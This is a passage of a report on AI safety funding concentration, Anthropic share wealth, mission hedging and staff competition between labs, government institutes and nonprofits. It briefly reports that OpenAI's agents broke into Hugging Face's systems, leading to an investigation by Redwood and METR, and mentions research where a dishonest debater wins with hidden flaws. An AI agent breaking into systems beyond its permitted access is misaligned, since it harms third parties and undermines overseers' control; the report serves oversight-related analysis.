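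Existing grantees are often best placed to spot a conflict between strategies. Before making a large grant to a lab-friendly research group, a funder could ask MIRI how it expected the grant to affect its own work, and it could ask METR the same question before funding a halt campaign. The funder would need to read the answers sceptically, since every group has a reason to exaggerate the harm a competitor for money would do. If the funder let any grantee block a proposal, it would also reject some of its best ones.

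## What happens when AI company wealth pays for AI safety

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had quickly become a large funder of AI safety. Its grantees worked on different problems, but many had budgeted for grants that never came, and others, according to Transformer, had to return money they had already received. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at about $32 million a year in AI safety grants.

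The boom itself also did some harm. People left other jobs to start organisations while money seemed plentiful. When the Future Fund disappeared, they were still in the field, so more applicants competed for the older funders' money than before the boom.

AI safety groups now expect a far larger windfall from shares in AI companies. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts from Anthropic's staff even if the whole industry collapsed, because the staff earned their shares legitimately. That removes the threat of clawbacks, the worst feature of the FTX case. But grantees can still fail together if their funders all depend on the same share prices, hold the same beliefs, or want to stay on good terms with the same company.

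### How many funders there are in effect

Eleven funders make most of the AI safety grants that outsiders can see. Rough public estimates from August 2026 put their combined giving for the year at about $1.8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit.

| Funder | Expected grants, 2026 | Share | Share squared |
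|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | 55.8% | 0.311 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350m | 19.5% | 0.038 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 13.9% | 0.019 |
| Macroscopic | $100m | 5.6% | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30m | 1.7% | under 0.001 |
| Six smaller funders | $63m | 3.5% | under 0.001 |

The squared shares add up to about 0.372. Dividing one by that sum gives the effective number of funders, about 2.7, which means the field is about as concentrated as one with fewer than three equal donors. If all eleven funders gave the same amount, the effective number would be 11.

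Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun making grants, and Tallinn and Moskovitz helped to start a new fund called Lightcone Commons. BlueDot and Lightcone Commons are both among the six smaller funders, and leaving them out lowers the result by less than 0.1. Money missing from the table could affect the result more. The true figure is about 4.0 if the estimates omit $400 million from many small donors, and about 2.2 if they omit $400 million in unpublished grants from Coefficient.

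The large entries are also uncertain. Longview's figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of its budget will go to a programme that also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. A stricter count, with $1.2 billion from Coefficient and $400 million from everyone else, gives an effective number of donors between 1.6 and 1.8, depending on how many donors supply the $400 million.

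The same method gives about 1.8 for 2025, so the field seems to have become less concentrated. But without the OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025, the 2026 figure would be 2.1. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a funder whose wealth consists of shares in a frontier lab.

### The shares behind the grants

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and fell below $83 within five days (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). By 3 December they had recovered to $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). At that price the company is worth about $2.2 trillion, nearly six times its February valuation.

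*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes how Anthropic, its employees and its founders plan to give away some of this wealth. The company has put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half its staff have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they give. The seven founders have each promised 80% of their stakes. The table values the published share counts and TechCrunch's estimate of the employees' pledges at two share prices.

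| Source | Value at $83 | Value at $119.68 | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $101bn | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $66bn | $96bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | $162bn | Partly from May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The total rose from about $249 billion to $359 billion in nine days. That increase is about sixty times what all eleven funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

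Most of this money probably won't go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may pay groups of people affected by AI directly, Amodei has presented the founders' pledge as a response to extreme inequality, and many employees want to pay for malaria nets or animal welfare. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic also calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even so, if donors spent only 5% of $359 billion on AI safety over ten years, they would spend $1.8 billion a year, as much as the eleven funders' total for 2026.

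The established funders have stakes in AI companies too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to their spokesperson (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether the shares will pay for Coefficient's grants. The New York Times expected the stake to be worth billions. It also reported that Moskovitz has publicly worried that Anthropic and AI are advancing too fast for society to control, according to an extract posted by Jacobine (2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

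The OpenAI Foundation has the least diversified wealth of all. Its stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $220 billion in the spring of 2026, when investors valued the company at about $850 billion.

### If AI shares fall together

These fortunes depend on several companies, but their share prices are connected. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes Anthropic as a widely used proxy for investors' bets on AI in general. Bad news about data centres or borrowing costs could therefore shrink the OpenAI Foundation's assets, Tallinn's fortune and Anthropic employees' pledges in the same week. If the funders' fortunes were equally volatile and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the variance formula for correlated bets would give about 1.5 effective funders instead of 2.7.

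The correlation is far from perfect, especially over short periods. On 23 November the Nasdaq index jumped about 6% after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. Coefficient's money from Facebook also provides some protection, though Facebook's owner, Meta, is spending heavily on AI.

Donors could reduce the risk by selling AI shares and buying other investments, but many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Grantees can protect themselves by keeping reserves. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, reported $10 million of revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites this drop as a sign that the field's funding is fragile. But annual revenue is a poor measure of financial health for a group that relies on a few large grants, since a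 nonprofit may record a multi-year grant all in one year. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for more than two years at that rate, whereas a new organisation without savings would have had to close.

### When donors share the same beliefs

Even when share prices are high, a project can go unfunded if the donors all think its idea is misguided. Transformer points out that many groups monitoring companies such as Anthropic employ people who see AI much as Anthropic's staff do. If Anthropic's staff become major donors, that worldview will gain still more influence over the field.

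Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold varied views, and some may fund unusual, speculative projects that a large foundation would refuse, as Manifund's regrantors do. But people who think it is wrong to build frontier AI seldom apply for jobs at Anthropic, so that view is underrepresented among the company's future donors. Transformer expects little of their money to reach MIRI or PauseAI, and equally little to reach groups that campaign against regulation. The likely bias therefore favours a particular middle position, not the industry as a whole.

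New donors may also rely on the same advisers. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that only a few dozen people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants. A busy engineer with $5 million to give may sensibly hand the decision to Coefficient, which seeks donors who can give over $250,000 a year. That would bring in more money without adding an independent evaluator. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group that Coefficient declined to fund, described the market as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." He had reason to be disappointed, and labs had released features similar to his tools, so Coefficient may have been right to refuse. But if it was wrong, he had few other places to apply.

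Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says there is plenty of room for other organisations and does not expect his own to dominate. Outsiders could more easily check whether he is right if new donors published who advised them. Ten donors who follow the same recommendations should count as one funder in the calculation above, even if none of them owns AI shares.

### Keeping a company's goodwill

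A group that evaluates an AI lab may soften its findings if it hopes for donations from the lab's staff. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but this rule doesn't address future donations. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers.

METR, one of those reviewers, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that its practice is usually stricter than this policy and that it has declined donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center, the nonprofit that publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier labs and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. When Transformer asked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published rules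 about donations from lab employees.

Such rules work best when the donor gives directly. An Anthropic employee could instead give to a pooled fund, whose managers then make a grant to an evaluator. The employee has less influence this way because the managers choose the recipient, but the evaluator's budget still depends on people who own Anthropic shares. A rule covering these gifts would require grantees to ask where their funders' money came from, and many would find a connection to Anthropic because Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in it.

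Giving away shares doesn't end a founder's conflict of interest either. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder helps decide how to cast those votes as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they owned when the company listed. So a founder could donate 98% of those shares and still help run the company that the grantees are supposed to criticise. A separate trust limits the founders' control because it can appoint most of Anthropic's board.

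Some evidence suggests that recipients of this money stay critical. SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. It ranks Anthropic first, which looks bad given those ties, but it has also lowered the company's score several times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

Redwood's role in investigating OpenAI is a more complicated case. OpenAI called in METR and Redwood after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. Without such grants, OpenAI might have had to investigate itself or pay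 a contractor, who would have had a stronger reason to please it.

Coefficient's money creates a different conflict, because its main donors invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A sceptic might suspect that this made Redwood too harsh on OpenAI, though there is no sign that it did. Berger told the news site Semafor that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but a company that disliked a future investigation could still use the connection to discredit it. That would hurt both halt advocates and treaty negotiators, who need hostile officials to believe the evidence about the labs.

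Published criticism can only show how grantees behave once they have money. If donors avoid funding people who want to constrain their company, the most critical groups will never start. Researchers could test for this by following groups with similar track records for five years and comparing the budgets of those that called for binding limits on AI labs with the budgets of those that recommended voluntary measures.

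### Whether AI shares are a hedge

The Next Web warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just as the need for scrutiny grows. Supporters of mission hedging expect the opposite. A charity hedges its mission by holding investments that do well when its problem gets worse, so that it has the most money when the need is greatest. A climate charity might hold oil shares, and an AI safety funder might hold AI shares because rapid progress would increase both the companies' value and the danger.

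Suppose $100 in AI shares becomes $200 if AI advances quickly and $50 if it stalls, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A mixed portfolio becomes $125 either way, so the expected amount of money is the same. If a dollar does three units of good when AI advances quickly and one when it stalls, the AI shares do better:

| | AI shares | Mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Money if AI advances quickly | $200 | $125 |
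| Money if AI stalls | $50 | $125 |
| Expected good, if a dollar does 3 units in the fast case and 1 in the stall | 325 | 250 |
| Expected good, if a dollar does 1 unit in the fast case and 3 in the stall | 175 | 250 |

If AI shares and other investments have the same expected return, AI shares are better for a donor exactly when a dollar does more good if those shares rise than if they don't. A rise would come with greater danger, which makes money more useful, but many other donors would also be rich, so the best projects might already have all the money they could use.

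Mission hedging fits the past year fairly well. Between February and November 2026 Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled, while METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The hedge also works when AI progress slows. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the financial firm StoneX, told Reuters that a slowdown in building data centres could slow Anthropic's development. Grants would then shrink, but dangerous systems would probably arrive later too.

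Over days or weeks, however, the argument hardly applies. Anthropic's shares rose by 45% between 24 November and 3 December, but nobody thinks the danger from AI grew by as much. A group that had to renew its grants on 24 November would have suffered from a market fluctuation unrelated to its work. Reserves and multi-year grants solve most of this problem without anyone having to sell shares.

The Next Web's warning is most convincing if share prices fall while AI keeps improving. Higher interest rates could cause this, as could price competition, since cheap Chinese models might destroy American profits without making AI any safer. The worst case is a serious accident, because frightened investors would sell AI shares just when officials needed more independent investigators, and funders would have less money to pay those investigators.

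Anthropic's shares are also a poorer hedge than a mixture of AI shares. People who support the inside-lab strategy because they trust Anthropic should worry most about a less careful company overtaking it. If that happened, Anthropic's shares would probably be worth little, so a donor who holds only those shares makes both their money and their safety strategy depend on the same company. Shares in its rivals and in chipmakers would be a better hedge.

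In theory, the Public Benefit Fund strengthens the hedge. Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half, and TechCrunch reports that the first extra 2% would come at about $124.50 a share. The fund would then hold 7% instead of 5%, so a 50% rise in the share price would make its stake worth 2.1 times as much. The shares came within $1.50 of that price in early December. But the hedge is useful only if somebody can spend the money in time. Founders may be unable to sell some of their shares until November 2027, and donors who put shares in donor-advised funds have no annual deadline for giving the money to charities.

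If governments agreed to halt the development of more powerful models for decades, AI shares would probably crash, and donors who held them as a hedge would lose money. Someone hedging a mission might accept that loss because the immediate danger would be lower. But alignment researchers would still have work to do during the halt, and somebody would have to pay them when AI companies were no longer making anyone rich. Governments might pay for the inspectors, but they might not pay for decades of independent alignment research. Donors who hope for a halt therefore have a good reason to sell their AI shares before it happens, while those who expect the race to continue have some reason to keep them.

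## Competition for staff among labs, government institutes and advocacy groups

Money for AI safety is growing faster than the number of people who know how to use it. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. All four strategies compete for staff. If a lab hires someone who would otherwise have tested models for a government or lobbied for a treaty, the inside-lab strategy may weaken the others without anyone intending it.

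### Who wants the same people, and what they can pay

Labs, government institutes, independent evaluators such as METR and alignment nonprofits all want researchers who understand frontier models. Labs, think tanks and funders also want policy staff who understand both AI and the US government. Campaigns for a halt compete less with the labs for staff because they mostly need organisers, lobbyists and writers.

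Many people want to enter the field. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, takes around 100 people at a time and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, which implies roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applications per round. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes, so these employers partly recruit from the same pool. The 80% figure does not distinguish alumni who joined labs from those who joined groups that criticise labs.

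Experienced people are harder to find, and governments can't match what companies pay them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, advertised a job evaluating advanced models at $121,785 to $197,200 a year (*Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026) and another at $85,447 to $187,093 (*AI Standards Architect*, 2026). NIST has recruited for the frontier team under a special hiring authority because of a "severe shortage of candidates". According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies offer even an average AI specialist.

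Unlike governments, labs can also offer staff shares, which give them a chance of a large gain. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, and by early December 2026 the company was worth about $2.2 trillion. Before allowing for the new shares issued since, shares worth $100,000 at the first valuation would now be worth about $3.7 million, though nobody could have counted on such a gain.

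Some nonprofits are trying to narrow the pay gap with labs. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it won't match the value of lab shares. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries. Advocacy groups have much less to offer. A former Center for AI Policy employee guessed that all direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, an eighth of Resolution's grant.

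Higher nonprofit salaries can also create conflict between safety strategies. The field gains a researcher if they persuade someone to leave finance for alignment research. But if the new hire comes from an advocacy group, that group loses staff to another safety strategy, and the funder may have harmed it as much as any lab that hires its staff.

Labs are also much larger than the other employers. The evaluator Apollo Research started with eight people in 2023 and now has around forty, according to Manifund. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's headcount.

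### From philanthropy to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace between leaving Open Philanthropy and joining Anthropic. He helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to the funder's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he explained that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his power over grants, especially since he was married to the president of an AI company. He also hoped to reach people outside the circles already worried about AI.

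Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff" and worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Anthropic therefore hired him from Carnegie, not directly from Open Philanthropy.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was Carnegie's president when Karnofsky arrived, has since joined Anthropic too. In January 2026 he became a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board. He left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*. He manages the company's relations with the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Losing Karnofsky did not stop Carnegie's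 work on AI, which in 2026 has included some of the most useful proposals for US-China talks, by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan.

Joe Carlsmith moved directly from Open Philanthropy, a funder, to Anthropic. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and later led a team that studied how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would start at Anthropic in mid-November 2025, about two weeks after his last day at Open Philanthropy. His job is to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

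Three of his best-known former colleagues on the team chose nonprofits. Tom Davidson moved to the research group Forethought in early 2025, and Lukas Finnveden joined Redwood Research that summer. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, where she helped write the analysis of OpenAI's accelerating progress. METR scrutinises the labs, and Redwood designs ways to control their models.

### Officials who joined the labs

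Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the White House's National Security Council from 2021 to 2025 and led the development of American export controls, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) lists him as Anthropic's head of national security policy. The Daily Beast's *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump* names two more recruits. Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, advises Anthropic. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic official and the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined in March 2025.

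The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence over government, counted 14 former senior Biden officials at Anthropic, 22 at OpenAI and nine at Meta in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

The government probably lost little from these hires, because most senior appointees leave when the presidency changes hands. Universities and think tanks are more likely to have lost out, since former officials often write and advise there until their party returns to power. Chhabra's move may even have helped the democratic-lead strategy, because he had built the chip controls and joined a company that lobbies for stricter ones.

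The hiring aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. Anthropic then looked for Republicans. 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, reports in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) that the company appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board.

The Revolving Door Project is campaigning for the next Democratic administration to keep people from AI companies out of senior jobs, above all in AI policy. This could do more lasting harm, because if the campaign succeeds, officials who joined a lab to learn how frontier AI works will be unable to bring that knowledge back to senior government jobs.

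In April 2026, the Trump administration blocked one such move when it dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of CAISI. It instead chose Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in Trump's first administration. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

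Chris Fall directed CAISI for three months. When he resigned in July, the director of NIST took over temporarily, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The administration later renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

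The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger of Coefficient has said both the American and British institutes have struggled to keep staff. Pay is probably part of the reason, but better pay would not have given CAISI a stable director or let its researchers publish. In this case, the government turned away a lab researcher who was willing to work for it.

### What an employer loses when its first choice goes elsewhere

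Suppose a government institute and a lab both want to hire Priya. She would do 100 units of good a year at the institute and 110 at the lab, so she picks the lab. The institute loses 20 units because its next candidate would do only 80. The lab gains only 5 because it could have hired someone who would do 105. Priya's choice leaves the world 15 units a year worse off, even though she does more good herself at the lab.

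The result depends on the runners-up:

| Institute's next candidate | Lab's next candidate | Institute loses | Lab gains | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 105 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| 95 | 105 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 70 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Nobody suitable | 105 | 100 | 5 | −95 |

Priya should therefore ask not only where she would do the best work but also where she would be hardest to replace. A lab that pays well and attracts many strong applicants can usually find another good researcher, but a small institute with a low salary cap may have to leave the post empty, which is by far the worst outcome in the table.

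The calculation assumes that neither runner-up already works on AI safety. If the institute's second choice comes from METR, then METR has a vacancy, which it may fill from Apollo. The loss to the field appears at the end of this chain, where either a newcomer joins or a job goes undone. When many trained beginners are waiting for jobs, a senior person's departure can eventually open a place for one of them, though the newcomer may take years to become as good.

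Carlsmith took some of this into account. He acknowledges the complaint that Anthropic is "sucking up" too much of the safety community's talent, and lists the dangers of groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, and too many of the field's people depending on a single employer. He thinks safety researchers should consider how much they would add at Anthropic compared with a nonprofit, a government or another lab. He concluded that the job of shaping Claude's character suited him unusually well and was notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere, which would put him in the table's third row. That is plausible for a philosopher who had spent years writing about the motives of advanced AI, but most engineers who join a lab can't claim the same.

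A campaigner for a halt would reject the table's numbers. If work at a lab speeds up the race, Priya's contribution there could be negative, and a more talented recruit would do more harm.

### Whether hopes of a job soften criticism

The prospect of a job at a lab can also discourage people from criticising it. When Anthropic published its case for a large American lead over China, Jeffrey Ding expected more debate than he saw in the following two weeks. He wrote in ChinAI that many people who could have criticised it well either worked for Anthropic, as several former Biden officials did, or hoped to.

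He gave no example of anyone who had held back. Paul Triolo, for one, criticised the paper sharply. Chhabra is a poor example of someone silenced by employment, since he was leading work on export controls before Anthropic hired him. The company probably recruited him because they already agreed. Such hiring can still weaken public debate, because an argument for chip controls sounds more independent from a former official at a university than from an Anthropic executive.

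Karnofsky's case is harder to interpret. In his 2024 post, he described his work as designing commitments under which companies would pause if their protections were not ready, and said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. Two years later he led the revision that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if other companies did not. The company may have influenced him, or he may have learned by working there that companies don't keep such promises when they face competition. His salary does not explain the change well, because he already had a large financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage.

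Carlsmith has stayed outspoken. In the post announcing his move, he gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and said that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the AI race unilaterally. Before he accepted the job, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He may write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he keeps its communications staff informally updated.

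But Carlsmith was well known and could negotiate, and even he expects some pressure from colleagues, confidential information and being busy. A graduate student who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has no such agreement and may choose a different subject. Researchers could look for the effect Ding describes by comparing what job applicants published about a lab in the year before they applied with what similar people who never applied published about it.

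### People who leave the labs

Supporters of the inside-lab strategy reply that labs train people who later strengthen other parts of the field. Geoffrey Irving's career is a strong example. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led a safety team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and in April 2024 joined the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In his first days there, officials asked him to help word the frontier safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit.

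When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the technical safety work he cared about fitted better inside a lab, which has the best models and the most computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he calls this a "bad take". Labs do have an advantage in some research, but he thinks groupthink and shared habits limit them to a narrow range of approaches, and that independent groups could find others that work.

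Irving left his post as chief scientist of the UK government's institute to move back to California for family reasons. Salary had little to do with his departure, and he remains an adviser to the institute. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded in June 2026 to do mathematical and experimental work on aligning superintelligence. Its grant was announced in the second week of July (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

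Irving also helped to train Beth Barnes, who now examines the labs. He told 80,000 Hours that he hired her at OpenAI, where she ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate its flaw. Barnes later founded METR and co-wrote its October review of Anthropic's risk report. A halt or a treaty would need people with her skills, some of which she developed at a frontier lab.

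Departures can also make the labs themselves less cautious. Irving remembers arguing with Dario Amodei in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained to behave well would continue to do so as it grew more powerful. Amodei was more optimistic, and Irving suspects that people with doubts like his own tend to leave, which makes the remaining staff more confident. Alexander's plan needs labs to stop at the brink of superintelligence, which they are less likely to do once their more worried staff have left.

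Coefficient, the field's largest funder, wants more people to leave their jobs and start ambitious AI safety projects. It believes many people, especially at frontier companies, could achieve more that way, and its Project Tailwind looks for such founders. The project is too new to have a record, but it gives lab staff a way to leave without giving up their income. Shares they have already earned should also make leaving easier.

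Money can also enlarge the pool of staff, though slowly. MATS began as a students' side project after a $250,000 grant in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave the independent researcher Joseph Bloom $25,000, enough for six months of work, and he now leads research on model transparency at the UK institute. The regrantors also gave $143,000 that year to help launch Timaeus, a research group that has since merged with Resolution. Manifund chose to publicise these successes, but they show that a little money can produce experienced staff in about three years, which is too slow if superintelligence arrives in two.

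### The shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers are the clearest example of a shortage that money alone doesn't fix, because the employers who want more of them already have plenty of money. A grantmaker who had recently left Coefficient estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. If funders give away $1.8 billion this year, that is $30 million to $60 million per grantmaker.

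Coefficient expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. But too few people applied, so it extended the application deadline to 24 May. It often hires fewer people in a round than it planned. When a strong candidate declines, Coefficient usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one, and the money may not be granted for another year. Coefficient is often in the situation shown in the last row of the table in Priya's example. It also closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free staff for other work.

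Funders also compete with one another for staff. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on using AI to prevent disease.

A part-time grantmaker for Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that the shortage was as serious as Coefficient suggested. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. His fund has people spend a month or two studying applications and then distributes millions. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that his fund should stop if it doesn't.

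The fund's figures partly support him. In 2025, its 12 recommenders allocated $34.33 million, or about $2.86 million each. If each worked on it full-time for one to two months, each moved money at a rate of $17 million to $34 million a year, not far below what Coefficient expects of a new recruit.

A senior Coefficient grantmaker replied that some good groups don't want to depend on one donor, that others could use more money but not well enough to meet the funding standard, and that some were waiting for an investigation. He also said that new staff would spend much of their time deciding which organisations the field lacked and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than judging an application. The shortage therefore seems more serious for creating new groups than for giving more to established ones, where a funder could move faster by accepting rougher judgements.

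Coefficient's hiring standards may make the shortage worse. An earlier account suggested that Coefficient needed people with about six years' experience. The senior grantmaker disagreed and listed several successful recruits straight from university or graduate school. A reader pointed out that all of them had attended Harvard or Oxford. An organisation can also take on only a limited number of beginners without experienced managers.

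Even if there were unlimited grantmakers, the shortage would only move to the people they fund. Coefficient made $52 million of Resolution's $160 million grant depend on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. If Resolution hires its staff from METR and the UK institute, the grant will produce less new safety work than its size suggests.

Regranting partly eases the competition for staff, because a regrantor can judge proposals in the evenings and keep another job. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have been lab employees, so a researcher who joins a lab may still contribute to work outside it.
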